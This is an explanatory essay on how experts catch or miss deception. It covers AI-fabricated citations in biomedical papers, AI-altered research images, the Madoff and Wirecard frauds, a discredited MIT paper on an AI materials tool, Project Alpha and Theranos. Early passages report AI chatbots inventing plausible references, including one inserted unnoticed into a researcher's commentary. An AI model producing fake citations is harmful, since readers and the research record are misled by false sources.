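Schön and Stapel had to make up their results by hand. Language models can now produce false material without anyone intending it, such as the common case of a reference to a work that does not exist. Maxim Topaz and colleagues looked for such references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations* (2026). About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The share was one in 458 in 2025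 and one in 2,828 in 2023. In an interview with Lin Zichen, *Is AI Creating a Crisis in Biomedical Research?* (2026), Topaz describes an extreme case, a cancer paper in which 18 of the 30 references that the researchers could check were fake.

A reader with no special knowledge can expose an invented reference in less than a minute by searching for its title. Judging it by appearance is much less reliable. Topaz describes invented references with correct formatting, a sensible date, a title that suits the paper and the names of real researchers in the field. Specialists may even find such references more convincing because they recognise the names.

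Topaz began the study after a chatbot added a fake reference to a commentary he had used it to polish. As a researcher who works on AI, he knew that it might invent references, so he checked them all. He still missed the fake one through several rounds of revision, until a journal editor questioned it.

The causes of the increase are uncertain. It became steep in mid-2024, which fits the spread of AI writing tools, allowing for the months between submission and publication. But Topaz and colleagues could not tell how many of the references came from careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers).

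The study also doesn't measure how good reviewers are at catching invented references, because it includes only published papers. If authors submitted ten times as many fakes and reviewers caught the same share, ten times as many would be published. The number published is also uncertain. Topaz reports that the automated system was 91% accurate, but according to Practical Neurology, the researchers estimated only how many of its flags were right, not how many fakes it missed. They also left out references without a PubMed identifier, so the real number may well be higher.

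The figures make it doubtful that reviewers routinely look references up. Topaz says earlier research had already found mistakes of some kind in about a quarter of the references in medical papers. Journals are also slow to correct papers after publication. At the time of the study, they had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz wants publishers to check references automatically before they send a paper to reviewers. He says the technology exists, but publishers would have to pay for it and change the way they work.

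### Forged images

A forged image may have no title to search for. Biologists often present evidence as a western blot, a picture in which dark bands show which proteins a sample contains and roughly how much of each. Making a band darker or lighter can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts would notice if an AI system had altered an image in this way.

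They started with 52 authentic images from 16 published studies, some western blots and others photographs of tumours grown in animals. They uploaded each one to ChatGPT Images 2.0 and asked in plain language for a different result, for example by telling it to keep the background and reverse the protein trend. A convincing forgery usually took five to ten attempts, and they discarded the failures. They then showed the authentic and forged images to 24 researchers with doctorates and more than five years' experience, all of whom reviewed papers for journals and knew these kinds of image well.

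The reviewers flagged 38.5% of the forgeries and 38.5% of the authentic images, so they did no better than chance at telling them apart. Observers judging whether strangers are lying do slightly better than chance.

Luo and colleagues caution that they tested only two types of image and only successful forgeries. The results therefore don't show how often a first attempt would fool anyone. But discarding the failures is realistic for judging resistance to deception, because a dishonest author would do the same.

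Experts in some other studies have done better. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists flagged 45.0% of AI-generated chest X-rays but only 7.6% of real ones, so a flag was evidence that an image was AI-generated. PetaPixel's *Scientists Warns That AI Images May Cause Havoc in Medical Research* (2025) reports on an experiment in which 816 German students judged microscope images of tissue. Those who had never studied such images were right 55% of the time, and those who had were right 70%.

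One possible reason for the difference is how much of the image the AI system had to invent. In the X-ray study, radiologists caught more of the images that a model had generated from a written description than of those it had made by altering a real X-ray. Luo and colleagues' forgeries all began as real images, so most of the detail that an expert might check was already correct. A forger with genuine material needs to change only the parts that affect the result. The studies also used different models and kinds of image, so this explanation needs a direct test.

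Experts also notice more when they have a reason to look. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* describes a study of 17 radiologists from six countries. Before anyone mentioned fakes, 41% noticed something unusual about the AI-generated X-rays. After a warning, they told real images from synthetic ones with 75% accuracy. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that many of the radiologists could already recognise the signs and had not been looking for them.

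*When expertise fails*, a small study of the skin disease vitiligo, found something similar. Thirty-one dermatologists looked at four photographs, one of them AI-generated. Trainees picked out the fake more often than senior specialists did, mostly by general impression. Once the specialists knew which image was fake, they could name specific biological inconsistencies in it. The study used only one fake image, so it can't establish that experience makes doctors worse at spotting fakes. But the specialists had knowledge that would have exposed this one and did not use it in time.

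Software is not yet a dependable substitute. The best of the three commercial detectors Luo and colleagues tried had an AUC of 0.79, well above the reviewers' but still unreliable, and the worst did no better than guessing. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, found that one free detector flagged 96% of AI-generated blots but also 46% of authentic ones. If 1% of the blots a journal receives are AI-generated, only about 2% of that detector's flags will be correct.

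Luo and colleagues recommend that journals ask authors for the original, uncropped images, and that reviewers look for biological inconsistencies, such as a protein band at the wrong molecular weight, instead of digital traces of editing. This would make better use of what reviewers know, but there is reason to doubt that they will do it unprompted. *Science "Detective" Finds "Impossible Proteins" in Hundreds of Papers* (Wen Lele, 2026) describes how the British investigator Sholto David listed 20 widely used cell lines that lack a working gene for some protein, then searched for papers whose western blots showed the protein anyway.

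David found 221 such papers published since 2004. In 49 of them, MCF-7 breast cancer cells appeared to contain caspase-3, a protein they have no working gene for. Researchers had publicly warned about this mistake in 2009. Some of the papers have features typical of paper mills, but others may come from honest scientists whose cells were contaminated or whose antibody stuck to the wrong protein. Either way, a reviewer who knew the cell line could have seen the contradiction in the paper itself, without any raw data.

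## Auditors and regulators facing investment and accounting fraud

Peer reviewers can ask for a paper's data, but they cannot force anyone to hand it over. Financial regulators can order a firm to open its books, and auditors can refuse to approve a company's accounts until they see evidence. Both also know that some of the people they check are dishonest. Bernard Madoff's fraud in New York and Wirecard's in Germany show whether regulators and auditors look in the right place and act on what they find.

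### What Madoff claimed to trade

Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, and his firm had a large and apparently genuine business buying and selling shares for other brokers. He also managed money for individuals, charities and investment funds. That part of the firm was a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser pays existing investors with money from newer investors rather than from investment returns.

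Suppose investors hand over $100 million and receive statements showing a 10% gain every year. After ten years the statements show a total balance of $259 million, but the organiser has at most the original $100 million, minus any withdrawals. The scheme can continue as long as new deposits cover the withdrawals, so the organiser needs to seem dependable more than brilliant. But the investments on the statements don't exist, and anyone who checks where they should be held will find them missing.

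Madoff said he used a strategy called split-strike conversion. He claimed to buy shares in large American companies, buy put options on a share index and sell call options on it. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, which limits the loss if the market falls. Selling a call gives someone else the right to buy at a fixed price, which limits the gain but brings in money to pay for the puts. If the shares are worth 100 at the start, the put price is 97 and the call price is 103, the investor ends up with

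min(max(*S*, 97), 103),

where *S* is the final market value of the shares, ignoring the cost of the options. This protects the investor from a crash but not from a small fall. If the market drops by 2%, the investor loses 2%. Madoff reported steady gains whatever the market did.

### Sixteen years of warnings

Madoff confessed in December 2008. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, then had its inspector general, David Kotz, investigate why it had not caught him. Kotz's team searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantial complaints and had known about two sceptical magazine articles.

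| Date | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Complaint about a firm that invested through Madoff | It promised "100%" safe investments with high, very steady returns |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Harry Markopolos, a specialist in options | Madoff's returns were impossible; by 2005, a Ponzi scheme was "highly likely" |
| 2001 | Articles in *MAR/Hedge* and *Barron's* | Nobody could explain or copy the steady returns |
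| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | The returns had borne no relation to the stock market for over ten years |
| April 2004 | Another investment firm's internal emails, which SEC examiners came across | Madoff could not be trading the options he claimed to trade |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor | The firm was secretive, and the investor had withdrawn over $5 million |
| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's money with his firm's and kept two sets of records |

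In 1992 the SEC came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud. Its staff suspected that Madoff's associates were running a Ponzi scheme and learned that he made all their investment decisions. They made sure the associates' customers got their money back, but seem not to have considered that Madoff might be repaying them with other clients' money. They also wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a clearing house that keeps the central record of the shares American brokers hold, but they got these from Madoff instead of asking DTC.

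Carrier Management (2013) reports testimony by Frank DiPascali, one of Madoff's deputies, about how the firm falsified the associates' accounts. Madoff told his staff to fix at least three years of documents. In one of them, an employee wanted to replace a transfer between accounts with a dividend from General Motors, because it would look less suspicious. Even an excellent analyst would see nothing odd in such a dividend. The first premise, that deception leaves traces in the material the expert examines, failed here.

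The SEC's examiners apparently did nothing about the 2001 articles until later complaints arrived, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). They also took more than six months to act on the hedge fund manager's complaint, although they considered him highly credible. A team in Washington began work only after a separate tip suggested that Madoff was front-running, or trading just ahead of a customer's large order to profit when the order moves the price. This is illegal, but the profits would have been real.

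The Washington team searched for front-running because that was its speciality, and some of its members never saw the manager's complaint. Kotz found that the team had drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), for data on Madoff's trades, but didn't send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In the Senate Banking Committee's hearing transcript, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz points out there would have been very little to review, since Madoff wasn't making the trades. After the team dropped the letter, the SEC moved its members to another project, and they never returned to this one.

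Meanwhile, a New York team began a separate examination in 2005, prompted by the other investment firm's emails. It too was looking mainly for front-running, but it noticed many other things. One examiner wondered who could be on the other side of Madoff's option contracts. Madoff replied that he had stopped using options in January 2004, which contradicted the emails and both articles. He first said he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also told the New York examiners that colleagues in Washington already had some of the information they wanted. This was how they learned of the other examination.

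The New York team decided in June 2005 that Madoff was not front-running. One examiner guessed that Madoff had unusually good information about orders in Europe, and the team closed the case without establishing how he made his returns. Ruling out front-running should have made the examiners consider a Ponzi scheme more likely. If they had initially given front-running a 60% chance, an honest explanation 30% and a Ponzi scheme 10%, ruling out front-running would have raised the chance of a Ponzi scheme to 25% (0.10 / 0.40).

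The SEC did go ahead with one outside check. Madoff had said that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London, so the SEC asked Barclays for the records. The bank replied that his firm had recently opened an account but made no recent transactions, and it mentioned a British affiliate that did business with a Madoff company. An SEC assistant director assumed that the trades had gone through a foreign broker, according to extracts from Kotz's findings in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. The reply gave the SEC a useful lead, but nobody contacted the affiliate, and the examiners did not remember seeing the reply.

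Markopolos's third submission prompted a formal investigation by the SEC's enforcement lawyers in New York. They asked Peter Lamore, who had taken part in the 2005 examination, for his view. In an email to a colleague, Lamore (2005) admitted that an earlier warning had "spooked" him, but said he felt much better after reading the analysis. He thought Markopolos was on "a fishing expedition" and lacked the examiners' detailed understanding of Madoff's operations. But much of that understanding had come from Madoff himself. The examiners' confidence that they knew him made them less likely to believe an accurate warning.

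The lawyers spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. In May 2006, two days before Madoff was due to testify, they phoned an NASD official and asked what he called "extremely basic questions" about options. He advised them to do more homework before taking the testimony, but they took it as planned. Madoff told them that all his clients' trades cleared through his account at DTC, and gave them the account number.

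Madoff later told Kotz that he had expected the SEC to call DTC the following Monday and "thought it was the end game, over." The SEC never called. NASD had also told the lawyers that Madoff held no options on a date they had asked about, and they did not follow up on that either. They drafted a letter to the European firms that Madoff supposedly traded with, but decided not to send it.

### What the clearing house would have shown

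Consultants working for Kotz later made the comparison with DTC's records. Paperwork that Madoff's firm had sent to one client fund showed the fund owning 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. DTC's records showed that Madoff's whole firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, about one four-hundredth as many. The consultants also looked at the trades that Madoff reported to another client in March 2005. For every stock and every day they checked, the reported volume was two to twelve times what his entire firm had told Nasdaq it traded.

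You don't need to understand options to see that these numbers can't both be right. A phone call to DTC might not have exposed the fraud at once, although Kotz told the senators it would have. Madoff could have said that he traded in Europe, though the consultants thought the European market in American shares was too small for that. On some days his clients supposedly held only US government debt, which a foreign institution could have been keeping for him. The consultants could not verify his options trading because the data were incomplete. Still, the examiners would have had a specific discrepancy to pursue, one far harder to explain away than suspiciously steady returns.

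The SEC had a legal right to the trading records, which ordinary investors and their advisers and auditors did not. Its inexperienced staff could therefore have made a check that Markopolos could not, however well he understood the strategy.

### Experts who did see it

The SEC's failure is only weak evidence about what the best experts can do, because some experts did see through Madoff. Markopolos had managed split-strike strategies himself, and he wrote in his submission that very few people had the necessary mathematical background (quoted in Skinner 2008). According to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*, he said his team took several hundred hours to work out the details of the scheme, but around four hours were enough to reach the basic conclusion.

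Harry Markopolos's 2005 submission to the SEC listed roughly 30 warning signs about Madoff. Some concerned the firm's arrangements. According to Institutional Investor's *The Number 29*, it had no independent auditor and only family members were close to the books. Others concerned the returns, which were too steady for the strategy. One of the best arguments was that Madoff's strategy would have needed more index options than the market could supply. This is a plausibility check, but it compares Madoff's story with a publicly available number that he could not alter.

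Not all of the evidence against Madoff was strong. Time's *Harry Markopolos really did have the goods on Bernie Madoff* quotes a newspaper's description of parts of Markopolos's submission to the SEC as little more than rumour. *Time*'s writer acknowledged the benefit of hindsight but couldn't imagine anyone reading the submission in 2005 without becoming deeply suspicious. The SEC's Boston office found it convincing and passed the case to New York because Madoff was there. The head of the Boston office personally wrote to his New York counterpart to stress the case's importance.

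Other specialists independently reached similar conclusions. The investment firm whose emails the SEC found had argued that the options exchanges were too small for Madoff's trades, and that he could not have found enough private trading partners. Kotz also found that many private firms had looked into Madoff and decided not to invest, often for the same reasons. These firms could not force him to show them anything, but they had their own or their clients' money at stake.

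These cases show that subject knowledge can be enough to recognise a fraud, but they don't show how often it is. Nobody has counted the specialists who studied the same returns and invested anyway, or the equally confident accusations that turned out to be wrong. The SEC receives hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, so it cannot assume that every detailed one is true. Markopolos thought there was a slight chance that the profits were real and came from front-running. His analysis showed that Madoff's explanation was false, but confirming what Madoff was doing required records that only the authorities could obtain.

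### Why nobody finished the checks

Lack of skill explains part of the SEC's failure. The examiners specialised in brokers, while the SEC's specialists in investment advisers would have known to verify the returns and find out who was holding the assets. The teams also did not understand how Madoff's trades were supposed to settle. But the staff who drafted letters to NASD and the European firms already knew whom to ask. They did not send the letters, and more training in options would not have changed that.

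The teams also had too narrow a mandate, which the SEC had imposed on itself. When junior staff wanted to go further, supervisors told them their questions were outside the scope of the examination. Once the SEC had classed a case as a front-running inquiry, it treated evidence of a worse offence as a distraction. The question of registration narrowed the enforcement investigation in much the same way.

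The SEC's incentives made it easier to stop investigating. Kotz told the senators that the agency overemphasized the number of examinations it completed, and that one supervisor ended the work at Madoff's firm because time was up. Another refused to let examiners visit the funds that invested with Madoff, apparently because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money. Examiners could expect trouble if they raised a false alarm, while investors would bear most of the losses from a missed fraud.

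Madoff also encouraged deference. He spent hours a day with junior examiners, telling them stories and claiming to be on the shortlist to chair the SEC. He became angry when they asked for certain documents. According to Cooley's *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*, a senior examiner reminded a junior one that Madoff was "a very well-connected, powerful, person". Kotz found no evidence that bribery, personal ties or pressure from senior officials had influenced the staff.

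The consultants thought examiners should learn to recognise agitation, secrecy and anger as signs of deception. The experiments on lie detection give little reason to expect this to help much, since honest people also get angry with inspectors. The consultants also made a more promising recommendation, that examiners be required to check a sample of trades or balances with outside parties whenever there are specific allegations of fraud. This would have helped even an unskilled or deferential team, because the examiners would not have had to decide whether Madoff deserved the suspicion.

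The SEC's incomplete examinations also helped Madoff keep bringing new money into the scheme. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his firm. Kotz found that this reassured people and encouraged more of them to invest.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Inexperience is harder to blame for the failure of Wirecard's auditors than for the Madoff affair. Wirecard was a German payments company worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, gave its accounts clean audit opinions for years. Confirming that a company has the cash it claims is among the most basic tasks in an audit.

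Wirecard said that much of its business came from partner companies that processed payments for it abroad, and that an outside trustee held the proceeds in accounts on its behalf. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not checked directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of this money. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

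After the newspaper published allegations of false accounting, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another large accounting firm, KPMG, to carry out a special audit. In its report of April 2020, KPMG said it could not confirm that the partner business had produced the revenue Wirecard claimed for 2016 to 2018, or that the revenue was fictitious. It also lacked adequate evidence for about €1 billion in the trustee accounts. Important records were missing, the partner companies had not cooperated, and KPMG did not accept Wirecard's explanations in place of evidence.

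By then the money was supposedly in the Philippines. When EY asked the two Philippine banks for confirmation, both said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing its balances were false. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion. Baker McKenzie's *Germany Wirecard board members liable for EUR 140 million* (2025) recounts that the money did not exist and that the company went bankrupt within days. EY's auditors helped to expose the fraud by asking the banks about the money, but they could have asked a bank years earlier.

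In both cases, the checkers treated documents from the people they were checking as if an outsider had confirmed them. The SEC got DTC's records from Madoff, and EY accepted images of bank balances from Wirecard and its trustee. The trustee was formally a separate party, but that is no protection if the trustee is part of the fraud or someone forges its letters. A bank statement is useful evidence because the bank has no reason to invent the balance, so it loses most of its value if the company being audited could have written it.

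The loss can be expressed as odds:

odds of fraud after seeing the document = odds of fraud before × (chance that a fraudster shows you such a document ÷ chance that an honest company does).

An honest company can nearly always produce a bank statement. If a fraudster can nearly always produce a convincing one too, the auditor learns almost nothing from seeing it. If the statement comes directly from a real bank, and only one fraudster in a hundred could arrange that, the odds of fraud fall to about a hundredth of what they were. Examining a forged statement more expertly would help only if the forger had made a mistake.

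Lack of skill seems to explain less of EY's failure than of the SEC's, since EY's auditors knew how to confirm a bank balance. They also had the authority to act, because auditors can withhold approval of a company's accounts if they cannot obtain proof of its cash. Deference is a more plausible explanation, as are incentives, since companies pay their own auditors. According to Ciferi, a blog about auditing, an EY employee alleged in 2016 that there was fraud at Wirecard and that someone had tried to bribe an auditor in India. Wirecard's own managers oversaw the resulting inquiry and shut it down, according to the blog. If that account is right, EY let the people under suspicion control the investigation as well as the documents.

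### What German authorities have found about EY

Germany's audit regulator, Apas, found that EY had been grossly negligent in its audits of Wirecard but did not find criminal intent, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). In 2023 Apas fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed audit clients in Germany for two years. EY dropped its appeal in 2024, saying it disagreed with some of the findings but wanted to end the proceedings. The newspaper reported that without criminal intent, EY's liability in a civil case would be capped at €4 million.

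The civil cases continue. In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered EY to give Wirecard's insolvency administrator access to its audit files, as Heise's *Wirecard scandal* reports. The administrator is seeking €1.5 billion.

Thousands of shareholders also want compensation from EY. In February 2025 a Bavarian court excluded their claims from a "model case", a procedure that settles questions common to many lawsuits at once. According to Deminor's *Bavarian Court Excludes EY from Wirecard Model Proceedings, Citing Jurisdictional Limits*, the court reasoned that EY had given its audit opinions to Wirecard, which then published them, so they were not EY's own statements to the market. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision in October 2026, as Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports. The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether EY owes the shareholders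 anything. Their lawyers plan to resume individual lawsuits that had been on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026).

Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, says he was a victim of the fraud. By September 2026 the judges in his criminal trial in Munich had indicated they did not believe him, according to *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). *WDH/Wirecard* (2026) reports that the judges plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027.

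## Whether technical knowledge protects the person who has it

Subject knowledge helped Harry Markopolos recognize Madoff's fraud, but EY's auditors also had relevant knowledge and missed Wirecard's fraud for years. How much such knowledge helps depends partly on whether the false part of a claim falls within the expert's subject, as two leading economists learned in 2025.

### Economists reading about materials science

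In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about a large, unnamed American company that had supposedly given an AI tool to the 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory. According to the paper, the scientists discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and those who were already the most successful gained the most.

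Two MIT professors praised the work in the *Wall Street Journal*. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, called it "fantastic". David Autor, a leading expert on technology and employment, said, "I was floored". The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Aidan Toner-Rodgers*.

In January 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, raised the first serious challenge in an email to the two professors. As Dugan and Lahart recount in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Elkan thought the AI tool sounded too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies that employed so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and he couldn't see why either would keep such a success secret. Futurism reports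 that he had experience in materials science, and that the professors took his questions to the university after they couldn't resolve them themselves.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). It did not publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy. 3M and Corning told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. He admitted to other students that he had faked an agreement to use a company's data, but maintained that the data were real.

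Wishful thinking alone does not explain why Acemoglu and Autor believed the paper. Autor hoped that AI would narrow the gap between more and less skilled workers, but the paper reported a wider gap. Acemoglu doubted that AI would do much for productivity, but the paper reported a large gain. They were well qualified to judge the paper's sophisticated economics, but the parts about materials were outside their field.

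On the day of MIT's announcement, the materials scientist Ben Shindel went through those parts in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025). The table combines his main objections with Elkan's.

| What the paper described | Why an insider might doubt it |
|---|---|
| One American company with over 1,000 scientists searching for new materials, spread fairly evenly across metals, biomaterials and other types | Very few companies are that large, and none of the likely candidates fits the mix well |
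| Hundreds of teams of similar size, doing similar work and recording the same measures | Real industrial laboratories are much less uniform |
| A highly effective AI tool for designing materials | The technology seemed too advanced for the date |
| One score for how closely any new material resembled existing ones, based on the positions of its atoms | The method is hard even for specialists, and scores for alloys and polymers are not comparable without further work that the paper did not describe |
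| A quality score based on properties such as refractive index | A new material's value often depends more on durability, cost and ease of manufacture, which are hard to reduce to one number |

Shindel also noticed that the similarity scores had almost the same distribution as those in a published study of drugs. He thought the pattern made sense for drugs but not for such a wide range of materials. An economist who knew the drug study might have found the resemblance reassuring.

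Shindel wrote his list after the paper had been discredited, so it shows what an insider could notice but not how many insiders would have noticed it. Months earlier, he had seen press coverage of the paper, thought its conclusion was reasonable and never opened the paper itself. Toner-Rodgers presented the work at an online workshop of the Materials Research Society in March 2025, but nobody has counted how many of the materials scientists there had doubts. Elkan's email is better evidence because he wrote it before the paper was discredited.

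Some of the clues required no knowledge of materials. Nearly every analysis gave a clear, statistically significant result. In the last month of the study, the company dismissed some scientists, mostly ones with poor judgement, which was exactly what the paper's argument would predict. Dugan and Lahart found that the number of teams in Toner-Rodgers's drafts fell from 421 to 221 between April and September 2024. An economist commented under Shindel's post that the company had seemed to have too many researchers and the paper had seemed like too much work for one author. The economist had noticed both on first reading, but had mainly felt envious of MIT students.

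A claim that spans two fields can therefore get past even very good experts in one of them. The remedy in this case took fairly little effort. Elkan could see that something was wrong without access to the data, just by knowing the companies that might have supplied it.

### Physicists testing magicians

Physicists usually study things that don't try to deceive them. A piece of metal bends at the same load whether or not the physicist is looking. Training in an experimental science teaches people to control for accidents and faulty instruments, but this only partly helps against an opponent who is watching them.

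The American magician James Randi set out to demonstrate this in a hoax called Project Alpha. In 1979 Washington University in St. Louis opened a laboratory for research on psychic powers, funded with $500,000 from the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell and directed by the physicist Peter Phillips. Two teenage magicians who were secretly working with Randi, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, volunteered as subjects and claimed they could bend metal with their minds.

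Randi also wrote to Phillips with advice on preventing tricks. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*, he recommended that the researchers:

- put only one test object in front of a subject at a time;
- never let subjects change the procedure;
- treat a subject's sudden demands as possible cover for a trick;
- have a magician watch the experiments, which he offered to do at his own expense.

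He also advised marking each object permanently. Phillips replied that he could run proper experiments without Randi's help.

In the early sessions, each spoon and key had a paper label on a loop of string. Shaw and Edwards swapped the labels after the researchers had measured the objects. When the researchers measured again, they were accurately measuring a different spoon under the same label, so a spoon that nobody had bent appeared to have changed shape.

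Another test used pictures in envelopes that the researchers had stapled shut. Edwards, alone in a dark room, pulled out the staples, looked at the picture and put the staples back, but he lost one and thought he would be caught. He told the *Washington Post*, in a report attached to the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983), that he asked to feel the envelope once more, announced what was in it and tore it open himself. The researchers recorded a success. A careful experimenter would look for signs of tampering such as a missing staple, but the procedure let Edwards handle the envelope again and destroy the evidence.

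Phillips told the newspaper that at one point he had been "80 percent sure" the powers were real. The way the laboratory chose its subjects made this mistake more likely. According to the Skeptic's Dictionary, about 300 people applied, though the psychologist Stanley Krippner (2016), in a review of *The Project Alpha Papers*, puts the number at a few dozen. Suppose that 300 people apply, two of them are skilled cheats and nobody has psychic powers. Less than 1% of the applicants are cheats, but a laboratory that keeps the two best performers will select both of them. An expert who looks for exceptional results can therefore face a far higher rate of deception than exists in the whole pool of candidates.

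Krippner describes how Shaw and Edwards climbed through a laboratory window at night and left signs of psychic activity for the staff to find. Phillips considered the correct explanation for this physical evidence, one involving "a couple of young rascals." He rejected it, and did not mention it to his staff, because he wrongly assumed there was no real motive for a trick.

In August 1981 Phillips showed a video of the two volunteers to other researchers at a convention, along with one in which Randi faked similar effects. The audience was sceptical. The laboratory then adopted much stricter controls, and the apparent psychic effects disappeared. The laboratory stopped working with the pair in 1982, and Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983.

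Phillips has a reasonable defence. In his introduction to the archive, *The Project Alpha Papers*, Phillips (2015) points out that the laboratory corrected its own mistake and that its later experiments were free of fraud. It had never claimed conclusive proof, and he intended the early sessions to be exploratory. Krippner reports that Randi himself had recommended, in a letter, starting with loose controls and gradually tightening them. But Phillips also acknowledges that he added words such as "apparently" to the first report only after talking to Randi and hearing a rumour that the volunteers were tricksters. Without those warnings, he would have presented the same mistaken findings more confidently.

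One laboratory with a special interest in psychic powers is too little evidence to estimate how often magicians would fool physicists in general. Krippner mentions another physicist who "saw what was going on right away", though his warning had little effect. The change in procedures after 1981 is stronger evidence about what protected the researchers. The new procedures left less room for sleight of hand, so the researchers didn't have to become good at spotting it.

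Randi also found evidence that other experts had missed. The Scottish parapsychologist John Beloff and his colleagues were studying a young man who claimed to bend metal inside a sealed cube, which he took home to work on. They could find no sign of tampering. Randi examined the cube and told them that someone had taken it apart and put it back together, and when they looked again the method was obvious. The young man never managed to bend the metal in two replacement cubes that Randi had made tamper-proof. Like the dermatologists with the fake photograph, Beloff's team recognised the evidence only after someone told them it was there.

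### What specialists could not see at Theranos

Randi could examine the cube, but specialists who wanted to examine the blood-testing device at Theranos, a Californian start-up, often couldn't. Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said the device could run a wide range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The American pharmacy chain Walgreens began offering Theranos tests in 2013 and eventually had 41 testing centres. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

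Shane Weber, a director of diagnostics at the drug company Pfizer, evaluated Theranos around 2008. He read one of its studies and its patent information, and spoke to Holmes by phone, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Scientist*. He also sent written technical questions. In his report, which Redwood City Pulse quotes, he called the replies "noninformative, tangential, deflective or evasive". He judged the study's nine conclusions "not believable based on the information provided" and advised that Theranos was of no diagnostic or clinical interest to Pfizer.

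Weber knew what a convincing answer would contain, noticed that he wasn't getting one, and recommended against a deal, even though he had not shown that the device didn't work. This is an advantage of technical knowledge, since someone without it might have found the same replies impressive.

Walgreens also hired specialists, but their doubts did not stop the partnership. Fortune (2016) reported that researchers at Johns Hopkins University were due to test the device for Walgreens in 2011 but never received one. In *Bad Blood* (2018), the journalist John Carreyrou describes a 2010 meeting at which Johns Hopkins scientists saw data that Theranos had brought. The scientists, who were experts in laboratory medicine, called the technology "novel and sound", but they were relying on the company's account and had not assessed the device itself.

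Carreyrou also writes that Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant for Walgreens, asked to see Theranos's laboratory and wanted to compare its results with a hospital's. Theranos refused, and Walgreens later excluded him from its meetings with Theranos. *Kimberly Toy v. Theranos Inc. Response to Motion for Summary Judgement* (2023), a filing by customers who sued both companies, similarly alleges that Walgreens sidelined its consultant "for asking tough questions".

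Access to the laboratory mattered because the test results alone might have looked good. The Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran the vast majority of its tests on conventional machines from companies such as Siemens. A specialist who compared those results with a hospital's could have found close agreement and concluded that the new device was accurate. The specialist would have had to know which machine produced the results to discover the deception.

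A refusal is hard to interpret, because honest companies have secrets too. Theranos cited "trade secrets" when the newspaper asked about its laboratory procedures, and a start-up with a working invention might have done the same. How much a refusal hurts the deceiver depends on the client. Pfizer had little to lose by walking away, but Walgreens executives worried, according to Carreyrou, that a rival chain would sign a deal with Theranos and that the technology would turn out to be real.

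Weber's scepticism did not protect the next company, Walgreens. His negative verdict stayed inside Pfizer, and Pfizer's reputation helped to sell the product. Holmes sent Walgreens a copy of the study he had rejected, now with Pfizer's logo on it. Weber confirmed at her trial that Pfizer had not approved this use of its name, Courthouse News reports. According to Fortune (2021), Walgreens's former finance chief testified that the company had been impressed by this and another supposedly independent report, and had not noticed that the research institute's name was misspelled on the other one.

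### Whether expertise makes people overconfident

Cases like these can't show whether experts are deceived more or less often than other people. Psychologists have run controlled studies on the narrower question of whether people who know a subject, or believe they do, become overconfident.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared information technology professionals with university students. Both groups answered numerical questions about the technology industry and about the students' university, so each group was expert in one subject and inexperienced in the other. For each question they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, but they were also narrower. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so experts' ranges missed the answer about as often as novices' did, and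 both missed far more often than the intended 10%.

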